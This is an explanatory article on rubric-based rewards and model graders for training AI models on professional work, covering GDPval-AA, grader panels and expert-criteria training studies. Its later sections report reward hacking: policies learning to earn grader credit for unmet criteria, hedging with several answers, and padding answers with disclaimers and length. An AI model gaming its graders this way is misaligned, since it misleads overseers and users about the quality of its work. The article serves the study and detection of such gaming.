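Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* describes its version of the evaluation, which uses a panel of model graders instead of OpenAI's single grader. AI models attempt the 220 public tasks with access to a command line and the web, and the graders compare unlabelled deliverables in pairs. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo scores on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. A score shows how a model compares with other models, but not how close its work is to a professional's.

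Panels of graders can be arranged in several ways, not all of which make a verdict more accurate. Artificial Analysis uses a majority vote of three graders for MLCR-AA, a test of reasoning about medical records. If each grader matched the consensus 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would match it about 84% of the time, slightly more often than a single GDPval expert. For Harvey LAB-AA, all three graders check the whole deliverable, and the score is the share of graders that pass it on every criterion. A reward calculated this way could be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives a policy more to learn from than a single pass or fail.

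AA-Briefcase, the evaluation of multi-week business projects, uses a cheaper panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only one of them makes each decision, and Artificial Analysis balances how often each is chosen. This doesn't make a single verdict more accurate, but it limits each grader's biases to about a third of the verdicts. If an OpenAI grader added six percentage points to the win rate of OpenAI models, sampling from the panel would reduce the effect to about two. Anthropic and Google models might get a similar boost from their own developers' graders, but the panel has no grader from the developers of Kimi or DeepSeek models.

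If graders are sampled during training, some could score a policy's attempts more harshly than others, which would distort the advantages. Artificial Analysis avoids this for rubrics by always assigning the same criterion to the same grader. A training run could do the same, so that the same grader would score every attempt at a task on a given criterion.

Version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase also allows for unreliable grading when it calculates Elo scores. It uses Crowd-BT, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. If *p* is the Bradley–Terry probability that deliverable *i* is better than *j*, and η is the quality of the grading, then

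P(grader prefers i to j) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

The formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model when η is 1, while at 0.5 the verdicts are random and carry no information. If η is 0.9 and a model wins 74% of its comparisons, the formula implies that a perfect grader would have preferred it 80% of the time (0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74). The correction widens the gaps that noisy grading had narrowed. Artificial Analysis reports that scores shifted but the order of the models largely stayed the same. The correction can't identify which individual verdicts were wrong, which would be the most useful information for training.

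Artificial Analysis estimates η from past AA-Briefcase judgements. A high value means that the verdicts are consistent with each other, but they would also be consistent if all the graders favoured polished slides. Majority votes have the same limitation, because a vote among three models can't correct a mistake that all three make. Only a comparison with experts can show how often graders share a mistake.

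The published 65.7% agreement rate may not hold for newer evaluations, because it was measured with a different grader on models from 2025. METR suspects that the lesson of its merge study extends to GDPval-AA, but its evidence is about tests, which examine much less of the work than a model grader does. OpenAI could check more directly by running GDPval-AA's panel on the deliverables from its original study, which used the same 220 tasks. It already has three expert verdicts on each deliverable, so this would give an agreement rate to compare with the 65.7%. A new sample of expert grades would still be necessary for current models, whose mistakes are harder to find.

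### Ranking models is easier than ranking attempts

The best evidence for model graders comes from questions with known answers. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) took five established tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. They collected answers from 10 to 27 models per test, then asked a model grader which of two answers it was more confident in, without giving it the answer key. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the grader's choices and compared the resulting ranking with the models' true accuracy.

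The two rankings were very similar. On four of the five tests, only 6% to 9% of pairs of models were in the wrong order. The fifth, SimpleQA, covers obscure facts, and the grader answered only 4.9% of its questions correctly, but it still put 80% of the pairs in the right order. When the same grader judged each answer on its own as correct or incorrect, only about 62% of the pairs were in the right order. Comparing answers worked better than judging them individually for three of the four weak graders that Remeli and Hardt tested, although a strong grader did about equally well with either method.

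These results support using model graders for leaderboards, where errors on individual answers can average out. Suppose model A does better work than model B on 60% of tasks, and a grader picks the better deliverable 75% of the time. The grader will prefer A on about 55% of tasks. Over 220 tasks, it would rank A above B about 93% of the time, and over 1,000 tasks it would almost always do so.

A grader can rank models by features that are little help in choosing the best of one model's attempts. This is a bigger problem for training than random mistakes, because training also averages over many attempts. In Remeli and Hardt's study, about 58% of the answer pairs had two correct answers or two wrong ones. Using only these pairs, the ranking of models was still fairly accurate, with 16% of model pairs in the wrong order. The grader couldn't have relied on correctness in these cases, so something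 else about the answers must have indicated which model was more accurate.

One clue was repetition, since some models keep writing after their final answer and repeat it or restate the question. Remeli and Hardt tested the effect by adding repetition to one answer in pairs that were both right or both wrong. Without added repetition, a grader preferred the first answer 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when they added repetition to the first answer and rose to 81% when they added it to the second. The effect largely disappeared when one answer was right and the other wrong.

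Models that repeat themselves also tend to be less accurate, so penalising repetition helps a grader rank different models. It is much less helpful in a GRPO group, where one model wrote every attempt. If all four attempts at a problem are wrong, the grader will favour the one that stops neatly, and the policy will learn to write neater wrong answers. Once it has learned to stop, the clue is gone. Remeli and Hardt did not test whether a model could win comparisons by training for them, or whether their results hold for open-ended work. (How policies exploit weak graders is a subject of its own.)

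To improve GPT-5's results on GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI had the model make four attempts and used a GPT-5 grader to pick the best. They also changed the model's tools at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much the selection helped.

### Grading research proposals

Model graders have done poorly at choosing between two plausible pieces of open-ended professional work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A reward for good research ideas would need this kind of judgement. Nobody can look up the right answer, and carrying out both projects to see which one worked would take months.

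The test has 92 pairs. To get labels that other researchers would agree with, Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, and kept only judgements that the researchers reported strong confidence in. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match the final labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

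A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. All the published scores are therefore what one might expect from models with no ability to judge the proposals, although Fable 5 may have had a little. With so few pairs, even the lowest score is more likely to be bad luck than a consistent preference for worse research.

The comparison with people favours the researchers somewhat, because the labels came from a discussion that the models did not take part in. But the filter for confidence removed the closest calls, so a policy's attempts at the same proposal would probably be harder to tell apart than these pairs. If a grader scored 60% on such attempts, its *J* would be 0.2, and the policy would still learn, though slowly, if the errors were random. At 50%, the policy would learn nothing about research and would instead learn any consistent bias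 the grader had, such as a bias towards ambitious language.

### Training with two graders

Most studies of graders measure agreement without training a model. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with each of five graders. They used medical and science questions with the rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues, and kept the rubrics fixed. On the English part of HealthBench, the model scored 0.257 before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterward, depending on the grader. The choice of grader made a difference of up to 4.3 points, slightly more than the 3.9-point gain from training with the worst one.

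Liu and colleagues then tried pairs of graders from different companies. Each grader rates an attempt from 1 to 5. The simplest reward is the average of the two ratings, but this gives an attempt rated 5 and 1 the same reward as one rated 3 by both graders, even though at least one grader must be badly wrong in the first case.

They solved this by dropping an attempt when its ratings were too far apart. In the medical experiments, the limit was 1.2 points. The algorithm replaces a dropped attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts in its group. The dropped attempt's advantage is then zero, so the update makes that attempt neither more nor less likely.

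One pair of graders could also express uncertainty. A language model assigns a probability to each possible rating before it gives one, and Liu and colleagues used all five probabilities. If a grader puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3, its expected rating is 3.6. This produces fewer exact ties than whole numbers do. Each grader's weight is

c = 1 / (1 + variance of its rating)

A grader that puts all its probability on a rating of 4 has a variance of 0 and a weight of 1. A grader that puts half on 1 and half on 5 has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. Their weighted average is (1 × 4 + 0.2 × 3) / 1.2, or about 3.8, while a plain average would be 3.5.

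| Grader or graders used in training | How the ratings were combined | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | Not applicable | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One grader | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | One grader | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | One grader | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
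| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Weighted by confidence, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

Averaging alone did worse than using the better grader. Dropping disagreements improved results for both pairs by three to four points, even though it removed only about 5% of attempts from the Gemini and DeepSeek run. Agreement is informative when graders make independent mistakes. If two such graders are each right about a yes-or-no verdict 75% of the time, they agree on 62.5% of verdicts, and 90% of those are right. But graders that share a bias will agree on wrong verdicts, and dropping disagreements will leave those in the training data.

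The size of the improvement is uncertain. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, training on every attempt gave a score of 0.314. Dropping about 5% of attempts raised it to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273. There is no obvious reason for dropping 2% to hurt when dropping 5% helps, so some of these differences probably come from chance variation between runs. Liu and colleagues also chose the limit using HealthBench prompts, which tends to favour the winning setting. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science with known answers, they ran each training method five times. The best pair of graders scored 0.412 and the best single grader 0.406, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

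GPT-4o mini graded the HealthBench answers and also helped train the best model. When Liu and colleagues regraded the answers with a model from a different family, the same method still came first. No physicians graded the answers, so the experiment shows that a model trained with two graders can score well with a third, but not whether doctors would prefer its answers.

Dropping disagreements may also remove the attempts that matter most. Liu and colleagues warn that one grader may have correctly spotted a danger that the other missed. In medical advice, the dropped attempt might recommend a harmful dose, and the policy would receive no signal against repeating it. A designer could send such cases to experts, but 5% of the 256,000 deliverables in the earlier example would still take about 23,000 hours to review. It would be more practical to have experts check a few hundred of them, find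 out which grader is usually right about each kind of mistake, and let that grader decide the remaining cases of that kind.

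## Does training on expert-written criteria improve the work?

Models trained on expert-written criteria meet more such criteria on new tasks, and often do better on outside tests too. There is much less evidence that professionals would prefer these models' work. Most of the results come from model graders, and companies that sell expert data ran many of the experiments. It is also unclear how much it matters that experts write the criteria, because training on criteria that a model wrote from good reference answers has worked about as well as training on criteria written by physicians.

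### From model-written rubrics to expert ones

Gunjal and colleagues started this line of work in 2025, but their main experiments used no expert-written criteria. They took about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers and had OpenAI models turn each answer into a rubric. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The full calculation gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 in the first four hours for safety, so the rubric made recommending 150 an essential criterion.

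The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o mini graded them. On HealthBench, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on the same grader's ratings without a rubric. This version gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10, instead of adding up weights. GPT-4o mini graded both the training responses and the HealthBench test, which could favour the trained models, but they also improved on GPQA Diamond, where the answers are known.

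Surge AI then tried rewards based on expert-written criteria. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 records and 23 software tools, where the model works as a customer support agent. A typical criterion is that the response identifies a power supply as too weak for the customer's graphics card. The team trained GLM 4.6, a large open model, on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. The reward was the share of criteria met, with all criteria weighted equally.

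Training with partial credit led to more fully correct work. After one pass through the tasks, the model met every criterion on 36.76% of 150 held-out tasks, up from 25.37%. It also handled details more accurately. When a task asked for orders placed within 30 days after a support ticket, the original model compared the dates inconsistently, while the trained model applied the limits correctly.

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of reward for writing and planning requests that need no tools. Experts wrote 1,000 training prompts, mostly business writing and scheduling, with 10 to 40 criteria each. Before each criterion was used, the expert who wrote it graded a sample response by hand and checked that the model grader agreed. The expert then edited the response to reverse the correct verdict and checked that the grader's verdict changed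 too. These tests exposed ambiguous wording. For example, one criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader counted "his heart" as alliteration, so the expert had to define the term more exactly.

The team trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of these prompts. GPT-5 mini supplied the verdicts for both training runs.

| Trained on | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft | Held-out CoreCraft tasks, every criterion met | 25.37% | 36.76% |
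| CoreCraft | BFCL Parallel, several software calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| CoreCraft | τ²-Bench Retail, customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| CoreCraft | Toolathlon, long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| ComplexConstraints | Held-out prompts, share of criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| ComplexConstraints | AdvancedIF, detailed instructions | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| ComplexConstraints | MultiChallenge, long conversations | 41.1% | 51.2% |

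The Toolathlon result is especially useful because Toolathlon runs programs to check the outcome of the agent's actions, so a model couldn't pass just by learning to write what GPT-5 mini scores highly. The share of tasks that the model solved in all three runs also rose, from 9.3% to 17.6%, so it became more reliable as well as more capable.

Neither experiment shows that expert criteria caused the gains, because neither trained a second model on the same tasks with a different reward. The CoreCraft model might have learned much of what it did from any sensible reward that made it practise with tools. The ComplexConstraints results also come from a single training run, so chance may have affected the size of the gains.

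A smaller experiment produced a smaller gain. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a version of Qwen3-4B on about 320 prompts with expert-checked criteria. The model's average score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Even this gain is probably overstated, because the same 81 prompts were also used to choose the best of ten saved versions of the model. The grading cost about $12.

### Long documents and GDPval

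*Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) comes closest to testing whether training on expert-written criteria improves GDPval-style work. Its 1,465 training tasks are questions about real professional PDFs, which experts drew from their own recent work. In one question of this kind, a technician who needs a part for a fryer has to use the serial number to find the right wiring diagram, then trace a wire across it. The rubrics average about 11 criteria.

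The team trained Kimi-K2.7, an open model, in three rounds. The first used a form of distillation, with no reward. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, wrote feedback on an earlier attempt at each task, addressing particular criteria in the rubric. A copy of Kimi that could see this feedback acted as a teacher, and training moved the original model's word choices towards the teacher's. The second and third rounds used reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per task and GPT-5.4 Mini as the grader.

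The reward depends on how serious each failure would be. A criterion weighs 1.0 if missing it would certainly make the answer unacceptable, 0.6 if it possibly would, and 0.3 if it probably wouldn't. Other criteria cover likely mistakes that the request doesn't mention. Making one of these mistakes costs 0.6, but avoiding it earns nothing:

reward = max(0, weights of criteria met − penalties) / sum of the positive weights

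Suppose a task has one criterion at each level and one mistake that carries a penalty. An answer that meets the two most important criteria earns 1.6/1.9, or 0.84. If it also contains the mistake, it earns 1.0/1.9, or 0.53. An answer that meets only the 0.6 criterion and contains the mistake gets 0, the same score as a blank page.

These weights are sensible, but the team didn't compare them with equal ones. Gunjal and colleagues made that comparison with model-written rubrics, and their policy scored 38.8% without the importance labels and 37.2% with them. Removing the criteria for common mistakes made no difference either. They suggest this may be because models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter. Experts may be better at this, but nobody has shown it in a training run.

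On 100 held-out PDF tasks, the share of answers that met every criterion rose from 11.0% to 13.0% after distillation, and to 24.5% after the first round with the rubric reward. The 24.5% is an average of four test runs that ranged from 23% to 27%. The answers did not get longer, so length does not explain the improvement.

Mehta and colleagues then tested the model on GDPval's 220 public tasks, where it had to use tools and produce files. GPT-5.4 Mini, which had also graded the model's outputs during training, scored these deliverables against rubrics. No professional compared them with a human's work, so the results can't be compared with GDPval's win rates.

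| GDPval result | Before training | After distillation | After first reward round | After second reward round | GPT-5.6 Sol (Medium) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (all points) | 6 | 8 | 13 | 9 | 14 |
| At most 1 point missed | 21 | 23 | 32 | 19 | 30 |
| At most 2 points missed | 25 | 28 | 40 | 26 | 39 |
| At least 90% of points | 43 | 55 | 72 | 53 | 85 |
| Average share of points earned | 0.571 | 0.742 | 0.703 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
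| Tasks with no credit | 54 | 10 | 29 | 10 | 14 |

Almost all of the improvement in the average came from distillation. The first reward round produced more excellent deliverables but also more complete failures, and the second returned the model to about its level after distillation. The experts' criteria may still have helped, though through the written feedback used in distillation, which was aimed at them, rather than as a score.

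The final model's results may also overstate its performance. The team tested it three times but excluded two runs because the model stopped after a single message of reasoning in roughly 40% of the attempts. Users might encounter the same failure.

Most of the gain came from deliverables that had previously received no credit. Among tasks that received some credit, the average score was about 0.76 before training, 0.78 after distillation, 0.81 after the first reward round and 0.78 after the second. On one leasing task, the original model worked out every resident, every date and the layout of the table, but never issued the command to write the file. The final model wrote both files and checked them. This is a real improvement for a client, but a program can check whether a file exists, so a company wouldn't need experts to teach a model to write one.

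### Banking, consulting and law

Mercor has used expert tasks in the style of APEX-Agents for several training runs. *APEX-Agents* (2026) describes a survey of 227 analysts, consultants and lawyers that Mercor used in designing the original evaluation. Each task takes place in a simulated company with its own documents, spreadsheets and email.

*Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports the first run. Applied Compute, a company that trains models for businesses, trained GLM 4.6 on 874 tasks, none of which appear in the evaluation. Before training, the model passed 3.8% of APEX-Agents tasks and met 12.1% of the criteria on average. After training, both figures nearly doubled. One task asked whether a company's payments to its shareholders complied with US tax law. The original model assumed that the payments matched each shareholder's stake and wrote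 a professional-looking memo declaring the company substantially compliant. The trained model did the arithmetic and found that the company had overpaid one shareholder in two different years.

*Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second training run with almost 2,000 tasks and a newer model, GLM-4.7. The model rose from 17th to 4th on the leaderboard, but the original and trained models used different agent software, so training may not explain the whole difference.

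Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) shows that agent software can greatly affect a model's scores. Before training a smaller model, the team reviewed its failures and found missing software packages and a PowerPoint tool that returned nothing even when it had worked. Fixing such problems raised the model's average reward from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training, about as much as one pass through the training tasks would have. Training on 1,928 expert tasks still helped, raising the pass rate of a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, from 16.11% to 27.29%. Most of that gain remained when the model was run with very different agent software.

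The same team found that some tasks graded on a model's changes to files were hard to learn because the grader couldn't see the work properly. These tasks became learnable once the team replaced the tool that extracted the changes. So a good rubric for a professional deliverable, such as a spreadsheet, is of little use if the grader can't read the file.

In *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, Robinson (2026) reports that Applied Compute's version of GLM-4.7 also improved on GDPval, with its share of wins and ties rising from 55.0% to 62.7%. Robinson describes GDPval as judged by experts but doesn't say who graded this run. The gain is encouraging but could be partly luck, because there was only one run, and with 220 tasks the margin of error on such a difference is about nine points if the two sets of results are independent. The model also improved on medical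 questions, although its training covered only law, consulting and finance. It had learned to keep details that the original model dropped, such as which veins to scan.

A weakness in the grading makes the earlier APEX-Agents results harder to interpret. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original criteria checked only whether the correct information was present, so a model could score higher by giving several answers to a question that had one. Some of the gains from training may have come from this kind of hedging, especially since the second model's final answers were about three times as long as the original model's. Mercor has since changed the grader and the tasks.

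Training on legal tasks has produced similarly mixed gains. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) describes a training run on Harvey's legal tasks, which have about 60 criteria each. On 180 held-out tasks, the average share of criteria that GLM-5.1 met rose from 85.3% to 91.3%. It met every criterion on 12.6% of the tasks (about 23), up from 5.9% (about 11). It did slightly worse in a few practice areas.

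By the companies' count, the model now met 243 criteria that it had previously failed because of vague or badly rounded figures, 185 that it had failed by not producing a proper file, and 70 that it had failed by inventing material. Exact figures and real sources matter to a lawyer, so this run seems to have improved the substance of the work as well as its completion. But GPT-5 Mini did the grading. According to Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, the team chose it because it matched 97% of the verdicts on which two stronger models agreed, which doesn't show how often it would agree with lawyers.

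### Do experts have to write the criteria?

Gunjal and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, varying only the source of the training signal, and tested each resulting model on 1,000 other prompts.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's rating, without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
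| Grader's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The two best methods performed too similarly to tell which is better. The physicians' rubrics even had an advantage, because physicians also wrote the test's criteria. Using reference answers mattered more than who wrote the rubric, and the answers were much more useful as a source of criteria than as examples to copy. GDPval's tasks come with a professional's finished deliverables, so drawing criteria from them might work there too.

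Other evidence favours human authors. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave model graders 1,147 pairs of responses and asked which response in each pair was better. The graders were 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. The models that wrote rubrics were good at listing a request's explicit requirements but often missed implied ones, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly visitors. *RubricRAG* (2026) likewise found that model-written medical rubrics lacked the detailed clinical criteria in human ones, and that a model wrote better rubrics when it was shown examples from similar questions.

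These findings don't necessarily conflict with the training result. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that would mislead a careless grader, such as a long, well-formatted response that was worse than a short one. They also wrote their rubrics from the request alone, whereas the best model-written rubrics in the HealthBench experiment drew on a reference answer. A small policy also makes many obvious mistakes that almost any rubric will catch. Expert-written criteria may matter more for a strong policy, whose remaining mistakes are subtle.

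Better model-written rubrics seem to train better policies. *RubricArmor* (2026) compared several methods of generating rubrics by training three small models with each, and its own method came first on 13 of 15 measures. The models learned from ordinary chat requests, so it isn't clear how far this applies to professional work. A comparison by Mehta and colleagues favours expert-written rubrics. Their model gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, while another team's model, trained with generated rubrics, gained 6.7. But they acknowledge that the two experiments used different starting models and methods.

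### Do experts prefer the trained model's work?

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, asked experts to compare research plans from before and after training. A model read published papers and extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each, so the rubrics were again model-written but drew on experts' work. The team trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and a frozen copy of it graded the plans. They limited plans to 750 words because early versions had grown much longer during training.

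In the final test, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans for 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes allowed per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the other plan for two. If each expert independently preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, the expected split would be about 34 to 3, so the unanimous results add little to the 70% figure.

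The experts' more specific answers show what the training had changed.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is the more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

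The policy had learned to write plans that covered more requirements but were less simple. Goel and colleagues think this happened because the grader was bad at judging cost and effort. As training went on, the grader rated the plans as more efficient, while a stronger model rated them as less efficient. Neither a rubric score alone nor a single question about which plan was better would have shown this.

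The study also supports using task-specific criteria. In a smaller experiment graded by a stronger model, a model trained with the full method met 29.7% of the criteria on new goals, compared with 20.9% for one trained only with general guidelines such as "no overlooked flaws". Training the starting model to copy reference plans made it worse. Copying expert answers had also worked poorly on HealthBench, but the reference plans in this study were vague summaries written by a model.

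### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would train the same model in four ways on the same professional tasks, with the same grader and number of attempts:

1. with rubrics written by experts;
2. with rubrics that a model writes from a professional's finished deliverable;
3. with rubrics that a model writes from the request alone;
4. with one general rubric for every task.

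The last version would show how much a model gains from practice alone. Each version would need at least three training runs to allow for luck, and the researchers should decide in advance when to stop training.

Experts who hadn't written any of the criteria would then compare deliverables from held-out tasks without knowing which model produced them. They should compare the model's work before and after training, and the work of the four trained versions with one another. They should also report results separately for cases where both models produced a usable file, so that higher quality isn't confused with producing usable files more often.

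If experts preferred one version 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons would usually be enough to detect the preference. A 55% preference would take about 800. At GDPval's grading speed, 800 comparisons would take roughly 1,450 hours and cost $69,000, far less than having experts grade the model's work during training. GDPval's 1,320 tasks could be split into 800 for testing and 520 for training. OpenAI is well placed to run the experiment because it has already given a version of GPT-5 extra training for GDPval.

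If the first version did clearly better, it would be worth paying experts to write criteria. If the second did equally well, companies could instead buy work professionals have already finished, as the Remote Labor Index did, and have a model write the rubrics.

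## How do models raise the grade without improving the work?

A policy can raise its rubric score without doing better work in two ways. It can learn to produce answers that the grader wrongly accepts, or it can meet the written criteria while getting worse at something they leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI found that a stronger grader largely prevents the first problem but only reduces the second, because the rubric itself is incomplete.

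### Credit for criteria the work doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own weighted rubric, written by a model and hidden from Qwen. They ran the training twice in each field, changing only the grader. The weak grader, the cheap GPT-4o mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria when grading answers Qwen gave before the training. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields.

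The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and it took no part in training. Every 25 steps, it graded the policy's answers to 300 held-out questions in each field. The team could then compare the policy's training reward with a score it had not trained on.

With the weak grader, the reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. To find out how much of the new reward was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training grader credited at one check but not at the check before:

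exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the policy is learning to write the shopkeeper's lease memo, and the grader's verdicts change as follows between two checks.

| Criterion | Weight | Training grader, last check | Training grader, this check | Panel members who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
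| Gives the last day for notice | 10 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Says that notice must go to the agent in writing | 8 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Warns that the tenant must repair damage | 6 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |
| Mentions subletting | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Recommends a next step | 4 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 28. The whole panel rejected two of them, with a combined weight of 12, so the exploitation rate is 43%. The repair warning doesn't count as exploited because one panel member accepted it. The next-step criterion isn't part of the calculation because its credit isn't new.

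With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the team trained larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on the medical questions with the weak grader, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

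The rise in wrong credits is better evidence of exploitation than their starting level. Before training, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria, and the policy met only about a quarter of them, so roughly a third of the credits the grader gave were already wrong. Training then made the grader less accurate, in effect, because the policy produced more of the work that the grader misjudges. The rule for noisy rewards that Gupta and Joshi describe assumes fixed error rates, so it would have been too optimistic here.

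The results on HealthBench follow the same pattern. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at the end.

The panel's verdicts can differ from experts' verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field, using a score that weights passes and fails equally. Panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 and the strong training grader scored 80, so some of the strong grader's apparent mistakes may be the panel's. The weak grader scored about 75, so its disagreements with the panel are better evidence of its own mistakes.

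The wrong credits fell into three types of similar size. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the grader does | Share of wrong credits | Criterion | Work that gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Names the two largest cost overruns and explains each | A construction report that names both and explains one |
| Treats something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | States that the patient is allergic to penicillin | A nurse's handover note that lists a different antibiotic but no allergy |
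| Accepts the right topic instead of the right claim | 29.4% | Says that the company recorded sales before delivering the goods | An audit memo with a general paragraph on when to record sales |

A policy rewarded with these credits would learn to mention every subject without finishing the work. In the nurse's case, the next shift could give the patient penicillin.

The two graders made the same types of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Under the grading instructions, a criterion already counted as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it, so repeating that rule probably wouldn't help much. Splitting the construction criterion into four, one for each name and each explanation, would make grading errors less likely. Experts could also write out the exact claim they want, as PRBench required.

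### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

Running three expensive models at every check costs a lot, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign that training had stopped helping which didn't require a panel. At each check, they showed the policy the rubrics and had it write ten answers to each of the 300 questions. They then calculated how likely the same policy was to write those answers with and without the rubric:

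gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

Suppose the policy gives the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer a typical probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it. The gap is the natural logarithm of 0.45/0.60, or about −0.29. If the probability without the rubric later rises to 0.52, the gap shrinks to about −0.14. The policy has become more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

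In all four runs, this gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so anyone watching only the reward would have kept training.

The method works because the policy wrote much better answers when it could see the rubric. Much of its shortfall came from not knowing what the graders wanted, rather than from being unable to provide it. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak grader never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

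The gap only measures how much of the rubric the policy has learned, so it would not reveal a bad rubric. With the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the answers had become worse in ways the rubric barely covered.

### Correct grading of an incomplete rubric

In the medical run with the strong grader, a panel of three models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

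| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model was better only at completeness, and its answers were nearly three times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues think the content of the rubrics explains this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the absence of something, such as false or irrelevant statements, had 8.6%. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, where the share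 met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add a disclaimer to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine.

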